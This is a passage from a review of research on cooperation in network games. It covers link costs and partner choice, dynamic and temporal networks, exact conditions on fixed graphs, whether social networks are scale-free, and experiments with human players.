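*Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) concludes that changing links or selecting partners often promotes cooperation where defection would otherwise dominate. Experiments can test whether people leave defectors as readily as the simulated players do.

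### Changing partners when links are costly

*Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007) combines partner choice with link costs. A player with k links pays h·k^a per round, where a is between 1 and 2. If a is above 1, each further link costs more than the last. Either partner can cut a link, but both must agree to a new one. They agree if each expects to earn more from the link than it adds to their costs. Two players with a partner in common know what the other did last. Otherwise, they rely on their trust in strangers, which they adjust with experience. Players start with no links, and each copies the highest earner among itself and its partners.

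Suppose that h = 0.05 and a = 2. The first link costs 0.05, the second 0.15 and the tenth 0.95. Two cooperators each earn 1 from their link, so a cooperator will keep up to ten cooperating partners and refuse an eleventh, because that link would cost 1.05. A cooperator earns nothing from a defector and would cut a link to one even if it had no other links. With T = 1.2, a defector would keep up to 12 cooperating partners. With h = 0.025 and a = 1.75, the lower-cost of two settings that Hanaki and colleagues examined closely, cooperators would stop at about 65.

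Across 10,000 combinations of parameters with 1,000 players, cooperation averaged 27 per cent, and many combinations produced none. The average was 37 per cent when link costs were high and 19 per cent when they were low. When link costs were low, cooperation also repeatedly collapsed in populations where nearly everyone had been cooperating. If a player with many partners starts to defect by mistake, it earns a great deal, and its partners may copy it before they cut their links. The same mistake does less harm when the player has few partners.

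This is compatible with Masuda's finding that link costs remove the advantage of scale-free graphs, because high costs make it unprofitable to have very many links in both models. Masuda's hubs have to keep bearing those costs, and cooperation suffers, whereas Hanaki's players avoid such links, and cooperation can survive without large hubs. Hanaki and colleagues note, however, that more cooperation does not always mean higher payoffs after link costs are subtracted.

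Letting players change partners also reverses the apparent effect of clustering. Assenza and colleagues found that more triangles helped cooperation on static scale-free graphs, at least for b below 2. In Hanaki's high-cost simulations, players who met only friends of friends cooperated about 11 percentage points less than players who met only strangers, other things being equal. Cooperators in a group strengthen one another, but the group grows only if it also takes in outsiders. So a static simulation could correctly show how a cluster of cooperators survives but wrongly predict which network leads to more cooperation over time.

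### If links change slowly

One defence of static networks is that people often change their behaviour faster than their relationships. Colleagues may try several ways of sharing work before one of them leaves the firm. If strategies settle before many links change, it makes sense to treat the network as fixed.

In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak show that when links change much faster than strategies, the network can be replaced by a well-mixed population with different payoffs. As links change more slowly, the outcome approaches that on a static graph.

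For example, suppose b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators are linked 80 per cent of the time, and a cooperator and a defector are linked only 20 per cent of the time because cooperators soon leave defectors. Two cooperators then each get an average payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A defector gets 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 against a cooperator, who gets −0.2, and two defectors get 0. Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, although defecting is still the better reply to a defector. The difference in link frequencies is enough to explain this change, without assuming a particular graph.

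*Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (2011) gives an exact threshold for a model in which connections mutate as well as strategies. In a large population where strategies rarely mutate, b/c must exceed

(3 + 3ν + ν²) / (ν(2 + ν)),

where ν is the mutation rate of connections multiplied by the population size. The threshold is about 16 at ν = 0.1, 2.3 at ν = 1 and 1.1 at ν = 10. Treating links as fixed when they actually change often could therefore make cooperation look much harder than it is.

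How fast links change relative to strategies is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between families and online markets. Santos and colleagues expected the two speeds to be comparable in realistic situations. They also cite a study of a social network whose overall properties stayed fairly stable while individuals' links kept changing. In that case a fixed degree distribution might be a good approximation, but one shouldn't assume that the same people remain hubs.

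Slow links do not explain where the graph came from, either. They may have formed over many years, giving strategies even more time to influence them. They also do not justify random starting strategies, which made such a difference in the 2009 growth model.

### An exact condition for any fixed graph

A different defence is to stop relying on one particular graph. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) derived an exact condition for cooperation on any fixed graph under weak selection. At each step of the donation game, a random player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a slightly higher chance of choosing one with a higher average payoff.

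The process starts with one cooperator in a random position among N − 1 defectors, and eventually everyone has the same strategy. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperator's strategy would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if it raises this probability, which happens when b/c exceeds

(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1),

provided that t3 is greater than t1.

These times measure how long two walkers on the graph take to meet. At each step, one of the walkers, chosen at random, moves along a random link. The time tn is the average when they start at the two ends of a random walk of n links, whose first player is chosen with probability proportional to degree. The walkers' paths trace strategies back to the players they came from. Paths that meet lead back to a common source, so players whose walkers meet quickly tend to have the same strategy.

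The formula follows from a comparison of payoffs. When a player gives up its strategy, its neighbours compete to be copied, and they are two steps from one another. A cooperator therefore has to earn more on average than a player two steps away. Let T be the expected time until everyone has the same strategy. The cooperator pays c for all of this time and receives b from a neighbour for a time T − t1, while the neighbour also cooperates. The player two steps away pays c for a time T − t2 and receives b for a time T − t3, since its own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. The condition is therefore

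−cT + b(T − t1) > −c(T − t2) + b(T − t3).

T cancels, which leaves b(t3 − t1) > c·t2.

If everyone has k links, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives t1 = N − 1, t2 = N − 2 and t3 = N + N/k − 3. With 1,000 players and four links each, cooperation is favoured if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 998/248, or about 4.02. In the limit of a very large population, this threshold is k, the number of neighbours.

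On a star, a walker alternates between the centre and the leaves, so walks of one and three steps are equivalent and t3 = t1. Selection therefore doesn't favour cooperation, however large the benefit. If two large stars are joined at their centres, the threshold is 2.5. For a large fan, which is a star whose leaves are also linked in pairs, the threshold is 8.

These examples are useful because players in network formation games often build such graphs. The connections model can produce stars, on which selection never favours cooperation in this setting. Bilò and colleagues' game can produce fans, on which selection favours cooperation only if it is very profitable. When link costs are low, both games produce the complete graph, on which selection also never favours cooperation. Showing that self-interested players would form a network therefore does not show that they would cooperate on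 it.

Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 players from ten models, including preferential attachment. Selection could favour cooperation on 71 per cent of them, and only if b/c was above the average degree. Even small graphs with the same degrees, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, could have different thresholds. So the degrees alone are not enough to determine how profitable cooperation must be for selection to favour it.

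This approach deals with one part of the objection fairly well. Unlike a random mixture of strategies, a single new cooperator among defectors is a state that a population with a history could easily be in. Weak selection also makes a fixed graph easier to accept. A game that has little effect on what people copy may also have little effect on whom they choose as partners, so the network may depend mainly on other things, such as family or work. But the formula then applies to minor behaviours, whereas the simulations in which hubs spread cooperation involve games that strongly affect success. Allen and colleagues found the formula highly accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's reproductive rate by 2.5 per cent.

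The formula does not determine which graph players would form or keep. Subtracting a link cost from every game does not change the threshold either, because average payoffs fall by the same amount for everyone. A player on a star would be just as likely to cooperate if each link cost more than it was worth, even though players who could cut their links would break up the star. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) also points out that the threshold is not enough to compare two networks, because it shows when selection begins to help cooperators but not how likely they are to take over.

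### One cooperator or many

The exact results also seem to contradict the simulations of Santos and Pacheco. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) states that, for the same average degree, networks with equal degrees have lower thresholds than networks with unequal ones, so by this measure hubs make cooperation harder.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation*, trace the disagreement partly to the number of cooperators at the start. Studies that begin with many cooperators and measure how many remain generally find that hubs help cooperation, while studies that begin with a single cooperator and calculate its chance of taking over generally find that hubs hinder it. Using accumulated payoffs does not resolve the disagreement, since Li and colleagues did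 so and still found a higher threshold on static scale-free networks.

Whether a network favors cooperation can also depend on how often players reconsider their strategies. *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023) finds that scale-free networks can help a single cooperator take over if some players update more often than others.

Li and colleagues' own solution, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, was to let links come and go. They took networks of 200 players with an average degree of 6 and activated a random 30 per cent of the links at a time. Scale-free networks then had a lower threshold for cooperation than networks with equal degrees, the reverse of the static result. When 70 per cent of the links were active, networks with equal degrees had the lower threshold again. A cooperator is less likely to take over a scale-free network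 than one with equal degrees, but when it succeeds, it does so faster, which is an advantage if the links will soon change.

The same pattern appeared in four records of real contacts, including face-to-face meetings among 113 people at a conference. Grouping the conference contacts into 30-minute periods made cooperation more likely to take over than on networks with equal degrees and the same number of links, while grouping them into six-hour periods made it less likely. Whether a network appears to favor cooperation can therefore depend on how long a researcher records contacts before drawing the graph.

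### Networks that change for reasons outside the game

In Li's model, strategies do not affect the links. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, also studied links that change independently of strategy, because they considered the effect of letting cooperators seek each other out fairly predictable. Networks also change for reasons unrelated to how cooperative people are, such as the seasons or a move to another city.

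In their main example, half the players form a star and the other half a complete graph, with one link between the two groups. From time to time, the groups exchange structures. If the network never changes, selection does not favour cooperation once there are 17 or more players, however large the benefit. If each player reconsiders its strategy about once between changes, selection favours cooperation in large populations when b/c exceeds 7. Cooperators spread in the star faster than they disappear from the complete graph. After the exchange, the cooperators left in the former complete graph are in a star and can spread too. With several such groups and 1,200 players, changing the network reduced the b/c threshold from about 188 to 3.5.

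Switching between networks helps cooperation only if it happens often enough and the networks have certain structures. In the main example, selection no longer favours cooperation if the network stays the same for more than about 2.4N generations on average, where N is the number of players. Su and colleagues found that switching between two random scale-free networks without separate communities made cooperation harder than on either network alone, because it broke up groups of cooperators. Another set of simulations split the links of one network into two parts and alternated between them. The threshold for cooperation was about twice as high when nearly all links were in one part as when they were divided equally.

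A simulation on a static network can mislead even when the game does not influence the network, and the error can go in either direction. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* (2021) finds that a changing network can make cooperation more likely to take over, but in one set of contact data the changing network favoured spite, which means reducing one's own payoff to harm someone else.

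Exact results for networks that players change in response to the game are still rare. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, describe such extensions as work in progress. The existing exact methods mostly assume weak selection and a population that ends up with a single strategy. They also require a lot of computing power. The largest published calculation covers about 5,000 players, whereas a laptop can simulate 160,000. For strong selection and players who cut links to raise their payoffs, researchers still rely mainly on simulations, in which they have to choose the rules for both linking and copying.

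## How well the graphs match measured social networks

Researchers who cannot derive a graph from players' choices can still defend it by showing that real people are linked in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether measured networks usually have power-law degree distributions, and the evidence is weaker for social networks than for the Internet or the web.

### How common scale-free networks are

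In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 network data sets from an online index. About half were biological, and the networks had between hundreds and millions of nodes. Some data sets contain more than one list of degrees, such as a directed network, which has one for links sent and another for links received. Broido and Clauset therefore split each data set into simple graphs, discarded those too sparse or too dense to be plausibly scale-free, and tested the remaining 3,662.

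Since power laws rarely hold for the lowest degrees, the procedure first finds the degree above which a power law fits best. It then estimates the exponent and tests whether the fit is plausible, with a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a true power law. Finally, it compares the power law with four other distributions on the same high-degree nodes. One of these, the log-normal (in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve), can also produce large hubs.

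Broido and Clauset sorted the data sets into categories that cover the different meanings of "scale-free":

| Category | Requirement | All networks | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No alternative fits better than a power law in at least half of the graphs | 46% | 41% |
| Weakest | A power law is plausible in at least half of the graphs | 29% | 48% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the power-law part | 19% | 31% |
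| Strong | Both Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% | 0% |
| Strongest | As Strong, but in nearly all of the graphs | 4% | 0% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% | 50% |

The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of the data sets and worse in 12 per cent, and neither fitted clearly better in the rest. Fungal networks, which would not be expected to be scale-free, made up 28 per cent of the collection, but leaving them out raised the Strongest category only from 4 to 5 per cent. Counting a data set if any of its graphs qualified raised the Strongest category to 18 per cent.

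The 2018 preprint of *Scale-free networks are rare* put 52 per cent of networks in the Super-Weak category, which requires only that the alternatives fit no better than a power law. The figures for social networks changed more before publication, with the share classed as Not Scale Free rising from 19 to 50 per cent. Neither version placed any social network in the top two categories.

The Strong category excludes networks with exponents above 3. This is reasonably fair to researchers who use preferential attachment graphs, because those graphs have an exponent of 3 and networks with higher exponents have smaller hubs than they do.

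### Power laws that hold only in the tail

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that real data never follow a pure power law. In their definition, the share of nodes with more than k links is

ℓ(k) · k^−(γ−1),

where ℓ(k) can take any form at low degrees but must change very slowly at high ones, so that doubling k eventually makes almost no difference to it.

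Preferential attachment itself produces deviations from a pure power law, which is a reason to allow for them when testing measured networks. If each newcomer brings two links, half of the players have two links and a tenth have four, a ratio of five. Under a pure power law with exponent 3, the ratio would be eight. The match is closer among well-connected players, where those with 20 links outnumber those with 40 by about 7.5 to one. A test for pure power laws can therefore reject networks generated by the best-known scale-free model.

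Voitalov and colleagues estimated the exponent γ by three methods in 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes, and counted a list of degrees as a power law if all three estimates were below 5. Of the 35 undirected networks, 49 per cent qualified, and 29 per cent had estimates below 3. They call the limit of 5 arbitrary, and it includes networks with rather small hubs. Under a pure power law with an exponent of 5, one node in 10,000 has more than ten times the minimum degree, compared with one in 100 if the exponent is 3.

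They also argue that no test can establish whether a finite network follows a power law in their sense. Suppose degrees follow a power law with exponent 3 up to about 100 links and then fall off exponentially, as they might if people had no time for more partners. By their reasoning, the cutoff becomes visible only in networks with well over 10,000 nodes (100²). Many simulations use populations of about 10,000, and data from a real community of that size might not show whether its hubs face such a limit.

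If newcomers choose partners with probability proportional to degree to the power 1.15, the network is not scale-free in the limit. But with an average degree of 4, its degree distribution looks like a power law until the network has about 10^17 nodes. An apparent power law is therefore no evidence that people choose partners in exact proportion to their degree, as preferential attachment requires.

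Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the dispute over scale-free networks to two different meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers mean the form a network would approach if it kept growing by the same process, while others mean a pattern in the data they have. Holme suggests keeping both concepts, and notes that researchers can't infer the growth process when nobody recorded the growth.

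Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tried to separate the effects of a network's limited size from real departures from a power law. They repeatedly drew random samples containing a quarter, half and three quarters of a network's nodes. If the network is scale-free, the samples' degree distributions should lie on a single curve once rescaled for size. The method classified 98 per cent of 1,000 preferential attachment graphs as strongly scale-free and the rest as weakly scale-free.

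Of 185 real networks, 27 per cent were strongly scale-free, 23 per cent weakly and 50 per cent not at all. Of the 39 social networks, 69 per cent were not scale-free and only 13 per cent were strongly scale-free. So even a method that allows for small samples gives little support for using scale-free graphs to represent social relations in general. The method can misclassify a very unequal log-normal distribution as a power law, so the true share of scale-free networks may be even lower.

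The estimated exponent can depend heavily on the fitting rule. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, applied two fitting rules to 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 10.6 per cent of cases, one rule gave an exponent above 3 and the other gave one below 3. For a network of co-authors in high-energy physics, the exponent was about 7 when the fit used the 58 best-connected authors and about 4 when it used the top 579.

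Both sides agree that a network's degrees alone are not enough to determine how it formed. Both also find power laws in at least some records of the Internet's structure, but in only a minority, or none, of the road networks they examined.

The exact form of the degree distribution may not matter much for simulations of cooperation. A hub with 200 links influences its neighbours in the same way whether the degrees follow a power law or a log-normal distribution. How many links the hubs have compared with other players matters more, as does whether they interact with everyone they are linked to in the data.

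### Which links resemble a game

A repeated social dilemma requires two people to spend time or effort on each other. Citing a paper or following someone online does not require effort from both sides. Co-authorship does, but a data set that adds up five or fifty years of papers also counts collaborations that ended long ago.

The directed networks that Voitalov and colleagues examined suggest that the distribution of links depends on which side makes the effort to form them. In 82 per cent of these networks, at least one of the two distributions, links sent or links received, followed a power law, but both did in only 24 per cent. Power laws were more common in the links received. In Amazon's network of product recommendations, for example, the number of recommendations pointing to a product followed a power law, but the number pointing from it to other products did not. One would expect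 this if making links uses up something limited and receiving them does not, although many of these networks do not consist of people.

Some social networks may also have so many links because the links are easy to form. In *Scaling laws in empirical networks*, Dutta, Ray and Clauset (2026) found that the social networks with the highest average degrees seemed to come from online systems, where connecting takes little effort. Serafino and colleagues classified 83 per cent of infrastructure networks, such as roads and flights, as not scale-free, and suggested that the high cost of a connection might be the reason.

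Even in networks where links take little effort to maintain, people may give most of their attention to a few contacts. *Reciprocity and the Emergence of Power Laws in Social Networks* (Schnegg 2006) cites a study of five email folders in which a few partners accounted for most of the traffic and most addresses for only a few messages each. It also mentions evidence that brain size limits how many relationships people can maintain. The email network of a Spanish university in Voitalov and colleagues' collection did not follow a power law.

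These findings suggest that time and attention limit the number of active partners, but they do not measure the link cost h in Masuda's simulations. Measuring h would require comparing how much a person gives up to keep one more partner with how much a cooperative partner provides.

### Exchange in six small communities

Schnegg argues that citations, co-authorships, joint film roles and sexual relationships each represent only a small part of social life. The best scientist is unlikely to also be the most popular actor, so a hub in one network may be an ordinary member of another. A network combining many kinds of relationship could therefore have much more equal degrees than a network of any single kind.

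Schnegg compared six networks of more demanding relationships, five of them from small communities in Africa and Mexico. The exponents in the table describe the number of links each person or household received. The last column shows the exponents that the same fitting method gave for preferential attachment graphs of the same size and density.

| Community | Links recorded | Members | Reciprocated | Fitted exponent | Under preferential attachment |
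|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, Mexico | Ritual sponsorship | 142 | 5% | 1.67 | 2.19 |
| Herero, Namibia | Support | 41 | 35% | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| Ju/'hoansi, Namibia and Botswana | Gifts | 73 | 49% | 1.05 | 1.93 |
| Pokot, Kenya | Transactions | 37 | 62% | −0.25 | 1.53 |
| Damara, Namibia | Food and other goods | 62 | 66% | 0.75 | 1.94 |
| Student fraternity, United States | Interactions | 58 | 51% | 0.35 | 2.02 |

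All six exponents are lower than preferential attachment predicts. They are low mainly because the networks have few poorly connected members, not because of the large hubs that a low exponent usually indicates. Under preferential attachment the lowest degree would be the most common, but this was not the case in four of the six networks. The graphs in the last column also have exponents well below 3, so we can learn little from the absolute values for networks this small.

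The size of a community also limits how many links its hubs can have. Pokot households received about 13 links on average, and in a neighbourhood of 37 households none could have had more than 36 partners, which is less than three times that average. A typical simulation has hubs with 50 times the average degree, which might exist in a city.

Schnegg found lower exponents in networks where people more often returned what they received (correlation −0.77). This is weak evidence because there were only six networks (p = 0.075), and fitting a straight line to so few degrees is much cruder than the methods used in the later dispute. But the proposed explanation is plausible. People with limited resources who want to return favours cannot give everything to whoever is already popular.

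Schnegg simulated the effect of reciprocity on a larger network, in which 10,000 players each chose someone to give to in each of ten rounds. With probability P they chose at random among those who had given to them before, and otherwise they followed preferential attachment. Raising P from 0 to 0.4 reduced the fitted exponent only from 1.98 to 1.78, so large hubs survived. But the lower quartile of the players' degrees rose from 3 to 7.

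This could affect cooperation even if the hubs stay the same size. On the standard graph, half of the players have only two links, so they readily copy a hub. If most people have at least seven partners, a hub competes with more neighbours for influence over them. This is a guess, because Schnegg did not run a cooperation game on these networks.

The Tlaxcala network came closest to a power law, although its links were very expensive. Ritual sponsors there support families at events such as weddings and graduations, and Schnegg suggests that only a few people could afford to sponsor many celebrations. High costs can therefore produce hubs if some people are much richer than others. A model with the same link cost h for everyone leaves out this possibility. Some of the difference between the Tlaxcala and Damara networks may come from the length of the record, because the Tlaxcala data cover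 all the sponsorships couples had entered into during their lives, while the Damara data cover ten days of exchange.

### Clustering, degree correlation and turnover

A graph may have realistic degrees but an unrealistic pattern of links. Dutta and colleagues compared each of 254 networks with 50 random configuration model graphs that had exactly the same degrees. They measured clustering as the share of connected triples of nodes that form triangles.

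Clustering in social networks fell with size at about the same rate as in the random graphs, but stayed higher by a roughly constant factor. Curves fitted to the social networks give an average degree of about 14 and clustering of about 0.07 for a network of 10,000 people. Newman's formula gives clustering of only about 0.008 for a randomly paired network with the same average degree and a preferential attachment degree distribution. But individual networks vary widely around the fitted curves, and average degrees at a given size can differ by a factor of nearly 100.

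Dutta and colleagues got a better fit when their random graphs preserved the networks' communities as well as their degrees. Communities are groups with many links inside them and fewer to the outside. The clustering in these graphs came very close to that measured in social networks. The configuration model and ordinary preferential attachment produce such groups only by chance. Communities may matter for cooperation, since a group of cooperators with few outside links interacts with fewer defectors.

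Degree correlation, or assortativity, is a smaller problem. It is positive if well-connected people tend to be linked to one another, and negative if they tend to be linked to people with few links. Dutta and colleagues found no division between social networks and biological and technological ones, although researchers had long believed that the former were usually assortative and the latter the opposite. Most of the pattern of correlations followed from the degrees alone, and the configuration model largely reproduced it. Their curve for social networks gives a correlation of about −0.05 at 10,000 nodes, close to the near-zero correlation in preferential attachment graphs.

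Turnover in links is harder to compare because most of these surveys treat each network as a single snapshot. Voitalov and colleagues left out networks with dated links to avoid choosing an arbitrary period over which to combine them. Neither preferential attachment nor the configuration model removes links over time, so either might match a snapshot of a social network well and still incorrectly predict whether the same people will be partners a year later.

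### Games on measured networks

Researchers can also run the game on a measured network instead of a random graph. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, did this with two co-authorship networks, a network of Facebook users in New Orleans, and a network of the Internet. They also used artificial graphs of 10,000 players to vary one property at a time.

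Iyer and Killingback started each simulation with half of the players cooperating and ran it for 10,000 generations. Players copied their neighbours according to the Fermi rule. When a player considered copying a neighbour, each of the two earned a payoff from one game with a randomly chosen partner, so hubs did not benefit from playing more games. Iyer and Killingback then averaged the share of cooperators over all cost-to-benefit ratios to give each network a single score.

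Average degree mattered most. In the donation game, cooperation prevailed roughly when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the average degree minus one. For the measured networks, this gives:

| Network | Nodes | Average degree | Clustering | Degree correlation | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy physics co-authors | 4,786 | 5.3 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| Internet | 14,966 | 5.4 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 4.4 |
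| Astrophysics co-authors | 16,910 | 23.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 22.2 |
| Facebook, New Orleans | 12,968 | 47.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 46.5 |

The simulations agreed reasonably well with this rule. The high-energy physicists and the Internet both had appreciable cooperation, although their clustering and degree correlation were very different. The two groups of physicists were similar in clustering and degree correlation, but cooperation was low among the astrophysicists, who had over four times as many links each.

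On the artificial graphs, unequal degrees reduced cooperation. Cooperation was highest on random graphs in which everyone had the same degree and lowest on graphs grown by preferential attachment. Santos and Pacheco, who let hubs accumulate payoffs, found the opposite. Iyer and Killingback suggest that hubs meet too varied a mix of players to support cooperation, and that clusters of cooperators therefore depend on players with few links.

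Changing the clustering of scale-free graphs from 0 to 0.5 made no appreciable difference to cooperation, whereas Assenza and colleagues had found a large effect with accumulated payoffs. Strong positive degree correlation increased cooperation, perhaps because it brings players with few links together. Iyer and Killingback speculated that competition between groups might therefore have favoured assortative social networks. But Dutta and colleagues found that social networks are not generally more assortative than other networks, which weakens that idea.

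The rule about average degree also has limits. In the textbook replication by Izquierdo and colleagues, payoffs came from one random neighbour and the benefit was about 6.3 times the cost. The average degree was about 4, so the rule predicts cooperation, but everyone soon defected. Players in Iyer and Killingback's model followed a different copying rule and often copied neighbours who had earned less. But Iyer and Killingback report essentially the same results when players can copy only neighbours who earned more, so this does not readily explain the disagreement.

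None of the four networks records costly face-to-face relationships, and the simulations keep every link without charging players to maintain it. Users in the Facebook network have 47.5 friends on average, and if all of them count as possible partners, cooperation needs a benefit of more than 46 times the cost. If users exchange costly favours with only five friends, and the same rule applies to the network of those closer ties, a benefit of just over four times the cost is enough. Researchers who use measured networks therefore have to decide which links to include, and that choice can affect cooperation far more than small changes in the shape of the degree distribution.

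## Experiments with people on fixed and self-made networks

A measured network can show who deals with whom, but a simulation also needs an update rule. The explanation of why hubs come to cooperate depends on players copying neighbours who earn more than they do. Researchers can check whether people behave like this by paying them to play the game on a network. They fix the links in some experiments and let the players choose them in others, where they can also see what kind of network people form.

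### A Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,229 students

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind. The players were 1,229 students aged 17 or 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, who all played at the same time on school computers. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours, and the share of players with k neighbours was roughly proportional to k^−2.7.

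In each round, players chose to cooperate or defect by picking one of two colours, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 units each from their link, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and nobody got anything from a defector. Dividing these payoffs by 7 gives the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma with b of about 1.43. Simulations predict that most players on a scale-free graph will cooperate at this value. After 51 rounds, the same students played 59 control rounds in which their neighbours changed at random each time.

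Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, starting at about 60 per cent, quickly falling to about 40 per cent and then drifting down to about 30. In the control, cooperation was low from the start, but everyone had already watched it decline in the first part, so this result is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

Players with many links did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, but there were few such players. The formula for the degrees implies that only about 17 of the 604 had ten or more neighbours. The largest degree was about five times the average, whereas a simulation with 10,000 players can have hubs with 50 times the average.

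The way the software displayed earnings also matters. To hide how many links the neighbours had, it scaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of links. If a neighbour with two links earned 10, a player with five links saw 25. A hub with 16 cooperating neighbours earned 112 by cooperating, but a neighbour with two links saw only 14, less than the 20 that player could earn by defecting against two cooperators. The display was therefore equivalent to showing average payoffs, and simulations with average payoffs produce little cooperation on scale-free graphs too. The experiment does not show what people would do if they could see a hub's total earnings.

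A smaller difference from most simulations is that the computer chose for anyone who took longer than 20 seconds. It repeated the player's last action nine times in ten and reversed it otherwise. The computer made about a tenth of all decisions, so about one per cent were accidental reversals. In the textbook replication by Izquierdo and colleagues, a one per cent chance of choosing at random cut cooperation to about half.

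### How people chose

The students mostly reacted to what their neighbours did. Those who had cooperated in the last round were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Among those who had defected, cooperating neighbours made little difference or slightly reduced the chance of cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had already found this pattern in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* and called such players "moody" conditional cooperators.

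Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, turned the 2010 data into an update rule. Suppose that a share q of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round. The player now cooperates with probability

0.38 + 0.62q if it cooperated last time, and

0.15 − 0.10q if it defected.

If everyone follows this rule and a share q of the whole population cooperates, the share in the next round is about

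q(0.38 + 0.62q) + (1 − q)(0.15 − 0.10q).

Cooperation starts at 60 per cent, falls to 49, 38 and 31 per cent in the next three rounds, and settles at about 21 per cent. Universal cooperation would also last, but only until somebody defected.

Degree does not appear in this calculation. A cooperator with half its neighbours cooperating goes on cooperating with probability 0.69, whether it is a hub with 200 neighbours or has only two. The hub still influences more people than anyone else, but its earnings do not make it more likely to keep cooperating or its neighbours more likely to copy it. This removes the mechanism by which hubs spread cooperation in Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

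Gracia-Lázaro and Cuesta's group simulated this rule with 10,000 players, including some who mostly cooperated or mostly defected whatever their neighbours did. Lattices, random graphs and preferential attachment graphs all produced the same level of cooperation as a well-mixed population. The network strongly affected only how earnings were distributed. But the rule does not include payoffs either, and its numbers come from an experiment with a single set of payoffs. People might react differently if cooperation were more profitable.

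The 2010 experiment was closer to the lattice model of Nowak and May. It put 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each and used the same payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, in euro cents. Cooperation fell from above 50 per cent to about 20. When Grujić and colleagues simulated Nowak and May's copying rule on the same lattice, either almost everyone or nobody eventually cooperated, depending on the starting positions.

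More than 70 per cent of the choices matched the last action of the most successful player nearby, but about as many matched after Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the players in the data. With only two actions, many matches occur by chance, so the high match rate is not evidence of copying. Everyone on this lattice had the same degree and could see their neighbours' payoffs, so a scaled display of payoffs cannot explain the lack of copying.

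The players also learned. In a second period on a fixed lattice, after a control period in which neighbours changed, cooperation began at only 32 per cent. The number of conditional cooperators had fallen from 125 to 91, and the number of players who always defected had risen from 15 to 33.

A later analysis, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), found that payoffs do matter somewhat. It covered 25 groups of 16 people playing 25 rounds on small lattices. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. Each condition used different people, so nobody brought experience from one to the other. Cooperation declined equally in both conditions.

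In these groups, people were more likely to change their action when a neighbour who had done the opposite had earned much more than they had. They copied success slightly more often than expected by chance. But they also often changed their action when all four neighbours had acted as they had, which breaks up groups of cooperators. Lattices had no advantage in simulations with rules fitted to this behaviour, even in much larger populations. Any copying of success was therefore too weak and irregular to produce the effects seen in the usual simulations, though the results do not show that people ignore payoffs.

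Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used a related game in which players contribute to a pot shared with their neighbours. They put groups of 24 people on five networks, ranging from separate clusters whose members were all linked to each other to a random graph in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. The network had no significant effect on average contributions.

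### When a fixed network does help

Cooperation may have failed in these experiments because it was not profitable enough. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction of weak-selection models that cooperation succeeds on a fixed network only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k.

An online experiment placed 1,163 people on rings, in groups of about 24, and linked each person to the nearest two, four or six others. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60. The experiment tested all nine combinations of benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and number of neighbours (k). Each group played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Players saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

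After some early adjustment, cooperation was stable in the three combinations with b/c above k but kept falling in the other six. It also fell when b/c was above k but players changed positions every round. In a laboratory version with 109 Yale students, where each player had two neighbours and b/c was 6, cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds on the fixed ring and declined when players changed positions.

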